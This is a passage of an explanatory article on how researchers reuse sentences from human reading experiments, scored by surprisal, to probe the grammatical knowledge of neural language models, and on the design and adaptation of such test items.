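# Using Sentences from Human Psycholinguistic Experiments to Test the Grammatical Knowledge of Language Models

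## What is a reading experiment, and how can a language model be given one?

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand and produce language. Much of it concerns reading, and a typical reading experiment uses a small set of sentences, often only two or three dozen. A researcher writes each sentence in several versions that differ in some point of grammar and as little else as possible. If people read one version more slowly than another, the grammatical difference is the likely reason. A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have run language models on similar sentences, and sometimes the same ones, to find out how much grammar a model can learn from its training text. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic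 Subjects*, trace the approach to a 2016 paper by Tal Linzen and colleagues on verb agreement. English allows *was* but not *were* after *The key to the cabinets*, and the question is whether a network gives *was* the higher probability.

### One item in four conditions

Readers tend to stumble at *remained* in the sentence *As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm.* Up to that word, *the waters* looks like the thing the ship crossed. But *remained* needs a subject, and *the waters* is the only candidate, so the first clause must have ended at *crossed*. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, which is a grammatical sentence whose opening leads readers to a wrong analysis that a later word rules out.

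Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, print the sentence together with three matched versions:

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb that can take an object** | As the ship crossed the waters **remained** blue and calm. | As the ship crossed, the waters **remained** blue and calm. |
| **Verb that cannot** | As the ship drifted the waters **remained** blue and calm. | As the ship drifted, the waters **remained** blue and calm. |

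The four sentences make up one item. Each version is a condition, and the word in bold is the critical region, where the researcher predicts that the conditions will differ. Other items in the set repeat the pattern with different words. One example from Futrell and colleagues is *When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle*, in which *struggled* replaces *scratched* in the versions that need a verb that takes no object.

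Two versions might seem enough. Suppose people read *remained* faster after *crossed* with a comma than after *crossed* without one. It would be tempting to conclude that the comma had saved them from the wrong analysis, but a comma might help for duller reasons, for instance by breaking a long string of words in two. The *drifted* sentences measure that duller help. A ship cannot drift the waters, so there should be no wrong analysis for the comma to prevent. What matters is how much more the comma helps after *crossed* than after *drifted*. Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction, and a design that crosses two factors in order to test for one is a factorial design, here a 2×2. (The word "should" is doing some work. As Futrell and colleagues mention, psycholinguists have argued over whether human readers use this fact about the verb quickly enough for it to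 matter.)

The ship item also controls for the length and frequency of the critical word, which is the same in all four conditions. Word length, word frequency and predictability affect reading so strongly that specialists call them "the big three", according to Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*. The words *crossed* and *drifted* are also matched in length, with seven letters each.

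### Measuring the reader

In self-paced reading, a participant presses a button to reveal each word and hide the previous one, and the computer records the time between presses. The method is cheap and works over the web, but the slowdown caused by a difficult word often appears a word or more later, an effect called spillover. In eye tracking, a camera follows the participant's eyes during normal reading. The eyes rest for about a quarter of a second at a time, then jump, skipping roughly three words in ten and sometimes going back, so the researcher has to choose among several measures of how long a word took to read.

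Forster, Guerrera and Elliot, in *The Maze Task* (2009), describe a third method, in which participants see two words at a time and must pick the one that continues the sentence. This forces them to fit each word into the sentence before they move on. Boyce, Futrell and Levy, in *Maze Made Easy*, found that the maze task detects and locates difficulty far better than self-paced reading. The ordinary version cannot handle ungrammatical sentences, because neither choice is a proper continuation at the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. Wilcox, Vani and Levy, in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), avoided this problem by pairing that word with a nonsense string and telling participants to choose the English word.

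Other methods do not time the reader. The N400 is a brain response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word is less expected. In a cloze task, people fill in a missing word without time pressure, and the cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it. In an acceptability rating, people judge how natural a whole sentence sounds, either on a scale or by choosing the better of two sentences.

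These measures can give conflicting evidence about what people expect. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, describes a 1983 experiment that shows this. People know that *A robin is not a bird* is false and *A robin is not a tree* is true, yet their N400 was smaller for *bird* than for *tree*, as if they had not yet taken the word *not* into account. When someone reports that a model behaves "like people", it helps to know which human measure they mean.

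### Why nobody reads the whole item

A participant who read all four ship sentences would know by the second one how it was going to end, and the garden path would no longer mislead them. So each participant sees an item in only one condition. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher makes as many lists as there are conditions and rotates the items through them, an arrangement called a Latin square. On the first list, the ship item appears with *crossed* and no comma, and the dog item with *scratched* and a comma. On the second list, each item moves on by one condition, and the rotation continues through the remaining lists. Participants then read every version of every item between them, and each participant reads the same number of items in every condition.

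It also sets a minimum number of items. Schotter and Dillon consider it highly unusual to collect fewer than six readings per condition from each participant. With four conditions, that means 24 items, which probably helps explain why so many sets have about that many.

Two dozen garden-path sentences in a row would still put participants on guard, so researchers mix in fillers, which are sentences of other kinds, included mainly to hide what the experiment is about. Stowe and Kaan (2006), in *Developing an Experiment*, suggest two fillers for every experimental sentence, so a participant with 24 items would read 72 sentences. If the experiment tests a rare construction, they advise against fillers that contain an easy, unambiguous example of it, because the reminder makes the hard examples easier and shrinks the effect the researcher is looking for.

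### The model's turn

Given the words *As the ship crossed the waters*, a language model assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The researcher looks up the probability of *remained*, adds *remained* to the text, runs the model again and looks up the probability of *blue*. The researcher does not ask the model any questions or have it judge the sentence.

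Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal. If *w* is a word and *C* is the context before it, then

S(w|C) = −log₂ p(w|C),

and the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 multiplied by itself three times over (2³). A word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, because 1024 is 2¹⁰. A word that is certain has 0 bits, and each further bit means that the word is half as likely.

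The surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words, because the probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given what came before. This is useful when the critical region is two words long, like *took off*, or when a model's vocabulary splits a word into pieces.

The better reason for using surprisal is its connection with reading time. Several studies of ordinary prose have found that the time people spend on a word rises linearly with its surprisal, though not everyone accepts that the relationship is linear. Futrell and colleagues therefore treat surprisal as the model's counterpart of reading time. The match is loose. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) found that syntactic surprisal from neural models predicts people's difficulty with garden-path sentences but underestimates how large it is (*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models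 Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model gives *remained* a probability of 1/8 in the version with *crossed* and a comma, and 1/1024 in the version without the comma. The word is then 128 times less likely without the comma, a difference in surprisal of 7 bits. In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues work out how to interpret such a difference as evidence about grammar. They use another garden-path sentence (*The old man the walls*), but their reasoning also applies to the sentence about the ship.

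Let X stand for the correct analysis, on which *the waters* begins a new clause. The probability of *remained* then has two parts:

p(remained|C) = p(remained|X, C) · p(X|C) + p(remained|not X, C) · p(not X|C).

If *the waters* is the object of *crossed*, then *remained* can hardly come next, so the second part is close to zero. Dropping it and taking logarithms gives

S(remained|C) ≈ −log₂ p(remained|X, C) − log₂ p(X|C).

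The first term reflects how likely this particular verb is, given that a new clause has begun with *the waters*. It varies a great deal between the sentences about ships and dogs but should be nearly the same with and without a comma, so subtracting one condition from the other cancels it. That leaves the difference in the second term, which reflects how strongly the context favours the correct analysis. If the comma makes that analysis practically certain, the 7-bit difference means that its probability without the comma is 1/128.

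This is an interpretation of the model's output, and the program need not contain anything that corresponds to X. Other influences cancel only to the extent that the sentences are matched. Wilcox and colleagues warn that a model can get a single pair of sentences right without having learned the general pattern, so they test sets of items and make their predictions about conditions.

A language model does not get tired or bored, and if the researcher resets it before each sentence, earlier sentences don't affect the results. The researcher can therefore test it on all four conditions of every item, without lists or fillers. Running the same model on the same sentence again gives essentially the same numbers, so testing it thirty times is not equivalent to testing thirty people.

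Some models, however, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, and a garden-path sentence loses its purpose if the reader can see the later words in advance. Ettinger dealt with this by using items in which the word to predict comes last.

### Grammatical, acceptable, easy to read

A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it. This has little to do with how likely anyone is to say it. Noam Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is the standard example of a grammatical sentence to which a good language model could assign a very low probability.

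Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to people. Linguists have traditionally called reports of this "grammaticality judgments", but Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, prefer "acceptability judgments". People report their reaction to a sentence, and the rules of the language are only one of the things that affect it. For example, *The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the cheese* follows the rules for English relative clauses but sounds bad to most people.

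Difficulty is the time and effort that reading takes, and it does not always match the other two. The ship sentence without its comma, for example, is grammatical but hard to read. Hu and colleagues put an asterisk on sentences that break a rule, question marks on marginal ones, and an exclamation mark on sentences like this one, which break no rule but give readers severe trouble.

Readers can also pass over a broken rule without slowing down. In their maze experiment, Wilcox and colleagues compared reading times across sixteen sets of sentences, nearly all of them pairing grammatical versions with ungrammatical ones. On thirteen of the sets, people read the predicted version faster more often than chance would predict. They did badly on reflexive pronouns that had to match a singular noun, as in *The lawyer who the judges fear hurt themselves*, where readers can miss the error because the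 plural *judges* is close by. English speakers know this rule, so reading time is not a direct measure of grammaticality. Overall, reading times separated good sentences from bad less reliably than an earlier study had done by asking people which of two sentences sounded more natural.

Surprisal combines all of this into one number. A word can have high surprisal because it breaks a rule, because it ends a garden path, or because it is rare or describes something odd, so researchers have to compare sentences to identify the cause. Futrell and colleagues compare the full stop in *As the doctor studied the textbook.* with the full stop in *The doctor studied the textbook.* Only the second string is a complete sentence, so this comparison tests a grammatical contrast. All four ship sentences are grammatical, so a difference in surprisal between them cannot show that a model distinguishes grammatical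 from ungrammatical sentences.

A garden-path effect can still be evidence about grammar, though less direct evidence. Futrell and colleagues argue that *remained* should be surprising only to a human or model that had treated the first clause as unfinished. A model whose predictions did not reflect clause structure at all would not show the effect, so showing it, as people do, counts in the model's favour in this one respect.

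In this line of research, a language model has "grammatical knowledge" of a contrast if, across many items, it gives the critical words higher probability where the grammar allows them than where it does not. This definition describes behaviour, and researchers dispute whether such behaviour counts as knowledge. Wilcox and colleagues, in their work on learning from strings of words, discuss three ways to interpret a good result. In the most cautious interpretation, the result is an argument against the view that people must be born with grammatical principles, since a general-purpose learner has reached the same pattern without them. In a bolder one, the model is a positive example of grammar emerging from general learning, and in the boldest, it is a worked-out model of what a speaker knows. Wilcox and colleagues hold that a trained network is not in itself a theory of how language works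 in the mind, any more than a human brain is.

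## Why reuse sentences from published experiments?

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the paper that started this line of research, took its sentences from Wikipedia rather than from experiments. (An LSTM is a type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read.) Verb agreement suits this method because the text supplies the right answer. A program finds present-tense verbs, cuts each sentence off just before the verb, and records whether the writer used the singular or plural form, so nobody has to identify the subject by hand. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million of these problems and set aside about 1.21 million for testing.

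### What the nearest noun can do

Most of the problems were easy because English subjects often stand right next to their verbs, which makes the nearest noun the subject. To measure how easy they were, Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns from each sentence, and it still picked the right verb form about 95% of the time.

The hard cases contain an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, such as *cabinets* in *The key to the cabinets*. One Wikipedia sentence has the subject *the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive*, which contains three attractors (*men*, *women* and *children*) and takes the verb *is*. Sentences with attractors are rare. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of the agreement cases in the corpus had no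 attractor and only 0.25% had three or more, so a model could get all the cases with three or more wrong and lose only a quarter of a percentage point in overall accuracy.

The language model in the 2016 study chose the wrong form in only 6.78% of all cases, but it did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A far larger model from Google, then the state of the art, made errors on 28.5% of sentences with just one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose natural sentences for their grammatical complexity instead of sampling them at random.

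Difficult constructions are hard to find in natural text. As Linzen points out, the collections of text that people have parsed by hand are too small to contain many examples. Automatic parsers can search more text, but they make more mistakes on complex sentences, which are the ones the researcher needs. Natural sentences also contain clues to the answer that have nothing to do with grammar. In *The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark*, the noun nearest the verb *bark* is the singular *park*, but parks don't bark, so a model could find the subject from meaning alone.

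To study how their network worked internally, Linzen and colleagues wrote 80 sentence openings instead of using sentences from their corpus. These were essentially psycholinguistic items, built on patterns like *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*. The two openings differ in one short word, which determines whether the next verb has to agree with *toys* or *boy*.

### What a published item offers

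Researchers who publish an experiment have already matched its sentences for word frequency and length. Controlling for frequency is as useful with a model as with a human reader, because rare words also raise surprisal. Controlling for length is unnecessary with a model, which has no eye movements for length to affect, but it does no harm.

A more important reason is that psycholinguists design contrasts so that a shallow strategy gives the wrong answer. Linzen gives an example of a contrast that a shallow strategy gets right. In 2001, John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman showed that a neural network preferred the English question *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* to the ungrammatical *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* A bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it and cannot represent clauses, has the same preference, because *who is* is a common pair of words in English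 and *who crying* is not. The network's preference therefore does not show that it had learned to move the verb of the main clause to the front.

In *The manager that the architects like doubted himself*, the noun nearest the pronoun is *architects*, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose *themselves*. In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Linzen built a test set from sentences like this, following a 2009 experiment with human participants. According to Linzen, their network's accuracy fell dramatically.

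Published items may also come with human responses, which let researchers see where a model behaves unlike people. In 1992 Kathryn Bock and Cooper Cutting studied agreement errors after openings such as *The demo tape from the popular rock singers* and *The demo tape that promoted the rock singers*. Linzen and Brian Leonard later gave the same materials to people and to neural networks. Both made more errors when a plural noun followed a singular subject than when a singular noun followed a plural subject. Psycholinguists had explained this asymmetry by proposing that plural nouns carry a grammatical feature that singular nouns lack. Nobody had built such a feature into the networks, so the statistics of ordinary text may be enough to produce the pattern. People made slightly fewer errors when the second noun was in a relative clause (*that promoted the rock singers*) than when it was in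 a prepositional phrase (*from the popular rock singers*), but the networks made many more.

However, human responses are sometimes wrong. Someone who continues *The demo tape from the popular rock singers* with *were* has made a mistake, and the researcher has to decide whether a good model should avoid that mistake or make it too. Linzen thinks no single model can do both.

The last reason people give is that the model needs no extra training, which Ettinger lists among the advantages of her own borrowed sets. The 2016 study shows why this is useful. Linzen and colleagues found that a network trained as a language model made 6.78% errors, while the same type of network made only 0.83% when trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The lower rate shows what the network can learn when trained for that task, rather than what it learns from text as a language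 model. But this advantage comes from comparing probabilities and applied to the Wikipedia sentences too, so it is a weak argument for using published items in particular.

### Why not use the examples in syntax articles?

Linguistics articles are full of contrasting sentences, and many illustrate subtler points of grammar than any reading experiment has tested. Linzen advises against using them unchanged. A linguist usually gives the simplest example that makes the point and trusts the reader to see which class of sentences it represents, but a language model may respond to an incidental feature of the example.

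Linzen cites a 2017 study by Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, who tried to predict people's acceptability ratings for sentences from a syntax textbook. The frequency of the rarest two-word sequence in a sentence predicted the ratings better than any other measure they tried, including the probability that a neural network gave to the whole sentence. A model could therefore do well on textbook examples just by detecting unusual word pairs, such as *who crying*. Linzen proposes an experiment that controls for such cues and includes enough examples of each construction.

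### The network as a participant

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, examined neural networks much as a psycholinguist examines a person. (RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, are the family that includes LSTMs.) They wrote or borrowed sets of items, publicly registered their analyses in advance, and used a type of regression that psychologists use to separate the effect of a condition from differences between individual items. They wanted to find out which facts about the sentence so far were reflected in the network's predictions, such as whether a clause was still unfinished.

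The 2018 paper and its 2019 successor contain eight sets of English materials, and four come from human studies. For one of these four, Futrell and colleagues adapted twenty sentence openings from a 1999 experiment by Edward Gibson and James Thomas. *The author who the editor* needs two more verbs, and *The manuscript that the author who the editor* needs three. Futrell and colleagues had each network generate nine continuations of each opening, then judged by hand whether they contained the right verbs. People complete the shorter openings correctly almost every time and the longer ones only about 40 to 60% of the time. The networks also did much worse on the longer openings, and they did worse than people on both kinds.

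Another thirty items follow a pattern that John Trueswell and colleagues used in 1994. *The witness examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable* is a mild garden path, because a witness might examine something. *The evidence examined by the lawyer* should be easier, because evidence can't examine anything. One of the two networks showed a small difference of this kind at *by the lawyer*, and the other showed no reliable difference.

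The 2019 paper uses the remaining two borrowed sets. Thirty-two items, including the one about the dog and the vet, come from a study by Adrian Staub, and the other thirty-two come from work by Whitney Tabor and Sean Hutchins on what happens when a reader holds a wrong analysis for longer. In *As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew*, several words separate *the book* from the verb that reveals the mistake. People have more trouble with this longer version than with a shorter one. In two of the four networks that Futrell and colleagues tested, the garden-path effect was smaller in the longer version, and in the other two it did not reliably change. The decrease is the opposite of the human pattern, but without the human results it would look like ordinary forgetting.

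Futrell and colleagues used psycholinguistic methods but wrote the sentences in the other four sets themselves. Hu and colleagues later adapted 33 of their 34 test suites from published work, much of it papers about language models, including the 2018 paper by Futrell and colleagues. So a suite with a psycholinguistic design may contain sentences that no human participant had read when researchers first gave them to a model. Even with the items from Staub, human reading times apply directly only where the wording stayed the same. The case for reuse is strongest when researchers keep the sentences unchanged, which they do less often than the label "psycholinguistic" might lead readers to expect.

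### Shortcuts nobody thought to block

Psycholinguists design test items to guard against strategies that people might use. A language model has usually processed far more text than a person could read, and Linzen calls recurrent networks exceptionally prone to memorizing particular sequences of words. A model may therefore succeed on some of these items without the grammatical knowledge they are meant to test.

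Wilcox and colleagues compare *The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated* with a version that ends *deteriorated painted*, in which the artist deteriorates and the painting paints. They put *who lived long ago* after *artist* so that a model could not succeed just because *artist painted* is a more likely pair of words than *artist deteriorated*. The added words separate *artist* from the verb, but it is still the nearest noun, so a program that matched the first verb to the nearest noun would pick the right ending without representing one clause inside another.

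One defence is to run a model that cannot represent syntax on the same sentences. Hu and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. They designed most of their suites so that this model could do no better than chance, and its overall score never rose appreciably above chance. Linzen mentions a study by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues that shows why this precaution is worthwhile. A model limited to the previous four words chose the correct Russian verb form in up to 91.5% of corpus sentences, so most of their full network's 96.1% score needed no syntax.

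A 5-gram baseline can only rule out shortcuts that fit inside five words, so the experimental design has to rule out longer ones. The word *ever* normally needs a negative word in the right place, as in *No bill that the senator likes has ever found any support*. Futrell and colleagues (2018) also tested *The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support*, where *no* is in the wrong place. Both English networks gave *ever* a higher probability there than in a sentence with no negative word, as though any earlier *no* were enough. Psycholinguists already knew that this misplaced *no* can mislead people, so it was an obvious thing to test.

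Pronouns are a better test of this worry because people may not share the weakness. In *The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself*, the pronoun refers to the lumberjack, and *hairdresser* should not affect it. For one network, *herself* was less surprising after *hairdresser* than after *soldier*, and the effect was as large as that of the subject's own stereotypical gender. Futrell and colleagues cite evidence that human readers ignore the second noun, although the maze experiment by Wilcox, Vani and Levy suggests that a nearby plural can make them miss an error. Whether or not people share the shortcut, the item exposes it, because a factorial design reveals any strategy that depends on something the researcher varied. The main risk comes from cues the researcher did not vary, like the position of *artist*.

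Meaning is one such cue, and researchers can remove it by making the sentence absurd. Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of corpus sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, producing openings like *The ideas rowing in the lamp economy*. Their networks did less well on these, but the drop was smaller than one would expect if they relied on meaning or familiar phrases. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of network that now dominates the field. They note that performance often falls with rare or invented words, and they list when and how models fall back on surface statistics among the open questions.

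A model's training text may include published test sentences, which could let the model score well without knowing the grammar. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that five of six models could reproduce questions and answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, word for word or nearly so. Their accuracy also fell when the wording changed. It is unclear how far this applies to grammar tests. An exam question has one right answer to memorize, but a full list of experimental materials includes every condition, even the ungrammatical ones, so training on it could make all the versions more probable without favouring the right one. A paper that prints only the grammatical version would be a bigger problem, because training on it could favour that version.

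### The critique in *Schrödinger's Tree*

In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) raise a doubt that would remain even if researchers blocked every shortcut. They think research has made language models appear both to have syntax and to lack it, partly because researchers mean different things by "syntax".

Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish the structure of a sentence from its coding properties, the visible signals of that structure. The sentence "the dog chased the cat from the room" has much the same structure in English and Finnish, but English marks who chased whom by word order and Finnish by endings on the nouns. Agreement is another coding property. It is limited in English, where it usually involves a choice between two forms, so guessing would be right half the time. In Basque and Georgian, a verb can agree with several of its arguments at once, such as its subject and object.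 A high score on English agreement therefore shows sensitivity to one coding property, which is much less than knowing the grammar of a language.

By the same reasoning, we shouldn't conclude too quickly that a model has failed. A model that ignores word order might still recover the structure from other signals. An English speaker can work out who is chasing whom in *chases the cats the dog*, because only *the dog* agrees with the verb. Kulmizev and Nivre add that one sound positive result shows that a kind of network can learn something, but no number of negative results shows that it can't. For example, Linzen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that training on word prediction was not enough for a network to learn agreement, but two years later Gulordava and colleagues got good results from networks trained only on word prediction.

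Kulmizev and Nivre also distrust averages. Some parsers with high overall scores have gotten almost nothing right on certain constructions. Averaging over several constructions also requires deciding how much each should count, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Kulmizev and Nivre would still keep averages, since statistical tests need them, but they want more specific analyses alongside.

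Defenders of the method have a fairly good reply to the point about coding properties. In 2019 Futrell and colleagues had already contrasted their work with studies of whether one word permits another. A garden-path item tests whether a model's predictions reflect an unfinished clause, and that is closer to structure than the ending on a verb. Hu and colleagues, writing a year before the critique, had gone beyond agreement too. They reported separate results for six groups of constructions, and most of their suites required several predictions to hold at once, which brought the score for random guessing down to about 25%. (Kulmizev and Nivre describe these sentences as coming from syntax textbooks, which would expose them to Linzen's objection. In fact Hu and colleagues used a textbook only to check their coverage, and found that they tested 16 of its 47 phenomena.)

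The sixteen phenomena are all in English, so the critique still largely holds on language coverage. Graichen and colleagues found that 69% of the articles they reviewed dealt with English alone. Their evidence partly supports the use of averages and partly undermines it. Models that do well on one kind of construction tend to do well on others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign of general syntactic ability, and it makes an average more meaningful than Kulmizev and Nivre feared. But on BLiMP, a large set of machine-generated minimal pairs, the median score was above 85% for every category of agreement and below 75% for six categories in which grammar and meaning interact.

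## How are items selected, matched and adapted?

Researchers who want to reuse an experiment's sentences cannot always obtain all of them. When Ettinger created her tests of BERT, she could get 40 of the short texts from one experiment and 120 sentences from another. For a third experiment, published by Fischler and colleagues in 1983, she had only the lists of nouns they had used to build their sentences.

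Researchers also differ in how much of the original material they keep. Ettinger left most of the sentences unchanged, including *The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served*. Futrell and colleagues adapted materials from Adrian Staub's reading study into 32 items, including the one about the dog and the vet. In their earlier work on recurrent networks, they borrowed only a design from John Trueswell and colleagues and wrote 30 items to fit it, including the one about the witness and the lawyer.

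The more a researcher changes the original items, the less the human results apply to individual sentences. Chow and colleagues, who ran the experiment, gave Ettinger their cloze data, so she could compare a model's predictions for the restaurant sentence with the words people had chosen for it. For a new item about a witness, the original experiment supports only the general expectation that the garden path should be milder when the subject is a thing.

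### Looking for a tempting wrong answer

Ettinger wanted items on which a model would go wrong if it ignored part of the context, so she looked for experiments in which the N400 and the cloze responses diverge. The N400 occurs so early that it can fail to reflect information that people use when they have time to think, such as the word *not* in the robin sentences. Items on which the two measures diverge therefore contain information that is hard to use quickly, and they come with a wrong word that seems right to anyone who doesn't use it.

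One of the chosen experiments is by Federmeier and Kutas (1999). In one of its texts, a man complains that a kiss has left red colour on his face, followed by *He finally just asked her to stop wearing that*, where the expected next word is *lipstick*. Across the texts, the expected word had an average cloze probability of 0.74. Wrong words from the same category, like *mascara*, averaged 0.004, and those from a different category, like *bracelet*, averaged 0.001. Yet the N400 suggested that readers partly expected the wrong words from the same category. The second sentence gives no clue on its own, so a model has to work out from the first what the man is complaining about.

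The restaurant sentence has a partner with the two nouns swapped, *The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served*. People doing the cloze task clearly distinguished the two orders, choosing a typical verb 23 percentage points more often in the order that suited it. But the N400 was about the same for both.

Ettinger treated the cloze responses as the standard of a good prediction and used the N400 to find hard cases, not to test whether BERT works like a human brain. Choosing difficult sentences is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often a model goes wrong on ordinary text.

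These sets test meaning more than grammar. All the versions are grammatical, even *A robin is a tree*, so comparing them can't show whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The restaurant sentences come closest to a test of grammar, because only the word order shows who served whom, but a model also needs to know that waitresses usually serve customers. Ettinger chose to focus on meaning because most earlier tests of language models had concentrated on syntax.

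### Fitting the words to the model

BERT's vocabulary contains common words whole, but BERT represents other words as several pieces. In Ettinger's tests, BERT fills one gap with one vocabulary entry, so it can't produce an expected word that is split into pieces. She therefore removed six of the 40 texts, leaving 34. The 120 restaurant-type sentences came in pairs, and she removed both sentences if the best ending of either was missing from the vocabulary. This left 88 sentences, in which every pair of nouns still appears in both orders.

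The filter removed more than a quarter of the sentences in the second set. It probably removed the rarer endings in particular, since BERT is likely to split those words. A newer model with a larger vocabulary could handle some of the removed sentences, but Ettinger applied the filter to the released sets so that later results would be comparable with hers.

She also replaced a few words. In a couple of the texts, she replaced a wrong ending with one from the same category that was in BERT's vocabulary. In the negation set, she changed *bass* to *salmon* because *bass* has more than one meaning.

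For that set, she had to rebuild the sentences from the 1983 lists of 18 subject nouns and nine categories. Each noun appears in four sentences, with a matching and a mismatching category, each with and without *not*, for a total of 72. People rarely have reason to say that a robin is not a tree, so she added 64 sentences from a 2008 experiment by Nieuwland and Kuperberg on whether naturalness matters. Half of these are things a person might say, such as *Most smokers find that quitting is very difficult*, and half are less natural, such as *Vitamins and proteins are not very good*.

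| Ettinger's set | Material she could get | Sentences or texts with endings | Items, counted as matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRAG-102 (common sense) | 40 texts | 102 | 34 |
| ROLE-88 (who did what) | 120 sentences | 88 | 44 |
| NEG-136 (negation), simple part | 18 nouns and 9 categories | 72 | 18 |
| NEG-136 (negation), naturalness part | 16 sentence frames | 64 | 16 |

The number in each name is a count of the combinations of a context and an ending, each of which Ettinger calls an item. If an item is a group of matched sentences, like the four about the ship, the sets are much smaller. CPRAG-102, for example, has 34 such groups with three endings each. *LM diagnostics*, the collection of files and programs that accompanies the paper, still uses the older names CPRAG-34 and NEG-88. These come from the first version of the paper, in which Ettinger counted texts and sentence frames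 for these sets instead of counting each ending separately.

One of the programs turns each set into a list of contexts and a list of target words. For example, *A robin is a* appears on two lines of the first list, opposite *bird* and *tree* in the second. For BERT, the program adds a marker for the gap. In her own experiments, Ettinger also put a full stop after the marker to make BERT more likely to predict a single word than the start of a phrase.

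Researchers can also deal with a model's limited vocabulary without removing items. For *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (2024), Huang, Arehalli and colleagues wrote new sentences using only words that occur in two widely used training texts, so that many different models could process them. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues trained replace an unfamiliar word with a label that preserves clues such as the ending *-ed*. If neither *crossed* nor *drifted* were in a model's vocabulary, both could get the same label, which would make the two halves of the ship item identical and the item useless. Models like GPT-2 avoid this problem because they build unfamiliar words out of pieces.

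### Changing the sentences but keeping the contrast

Hu and colleagues' 34 suites typically contain 20 to 30 items each. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website and programs for sharing such suites, built so that linguists could write tests without knowing how to run a model.

Most of the suites come from earlier research on models, so a suite may be connected to a human experiment only through an earlier model study. For instance, the agreement and reflexive suites come from Marvin and Linzen's test set, and the garden-path suites come from Futrell and colleagues. For the type of garden path in the ship sentence, Hu and colleagues cite Staub's study and four others, the oldest from 1982, but they take the contrast from this literature rather than a particular list of sentences.

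The same contrast can be tested with different controls. In the ship item, *drifted* prevents the wrong analysis because it can't take an object. Another suite keeps *crossed* but gives it an object, as in *As the ship crossed the sea the waters remained blue and calm*, which makes the sentence two words longer. Because each control holds constant what the other changes, a model that passes both suites is less likely to be responding to the particular verb or to the length.

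Hu and colleagues also lengthened some sentences, for example by changing *the waters* to *the waters of the Atlantic Ocean*. Five of their suites have a second version with an addition like this just before the critical region. The extra words make sense but should not affect the grammatical contrast, so a model with the right expectation should still have it after them. In the agreement suites, the added phrase also contains a misleading noun, as in *The farmer near the clerks knows many people*.

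Adding words can introduce a new difference, since it also moves the critical word further from the start of the sentence. Futrell and colleagues found a neat way around this in the items they based on Tabor and Hutchins. They compared these two openings:

- *As the author studying Babylon in ancient times wrote the book grew*
- *As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew*

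Both have eleven words before *grew*. Moving the phrase about Babylon from the author to the book separates *the book* from *grew* without making the opening longer.

The verbs must also be chosen carefully. Hu and colleagues test whether models connect *what* with a missing object in sentences like *I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests*. They make the ungrammatical version by replacing *what* with *that*. They chose verbs like *grabbed*, which need an object, because with *ate* the version with *that* would also be grammatical and there would be no contrast to test.

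Sometimes the researcher has to check that a model has learned the words well enough for the test to make sense. Futrell and colleagues used government employment statistics to help pick 30 occupations with strong gender stereotypes, such as lumberjack and hairdresser. They then tried each network on simple sentences such as *The hairdresser washed herself*. One of the two English networks showed no reliable preference for the stereotypical pronoun, so they left it out of the main test. If the network had failed that test, the result would not have been evidence about its grammar, because it might not have associated the nouns with a gender.

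After this much rewriting, the human data from the original experiments no longer apply to the sentences. One remedy is to collect new data, as Wilcox and colleagues did in their maze experiment. They adapted for human readers sixteen of Hu and colleagues' suites, whose designs came from earlier experiments on people. Each suite had 20 to 25 items, and thirty people read each item.

Hu and colleagues report that the suites cover 16 out of 47 textbook grammatical phenomena, which is a generous count. They counted a phenomenon as covered if success on some suite depended on it, even if nobody had designed the suite to test it. For example, they counted parts of speech because one suite requires a model to distinguish nouns from verbs.

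### Marking the regions

A program can't compare the critical words until someone has marked where they are. Gauthier and colleagues' file format divides every sentence into regions and gives each region a name. They use the farmer sentence as their example:

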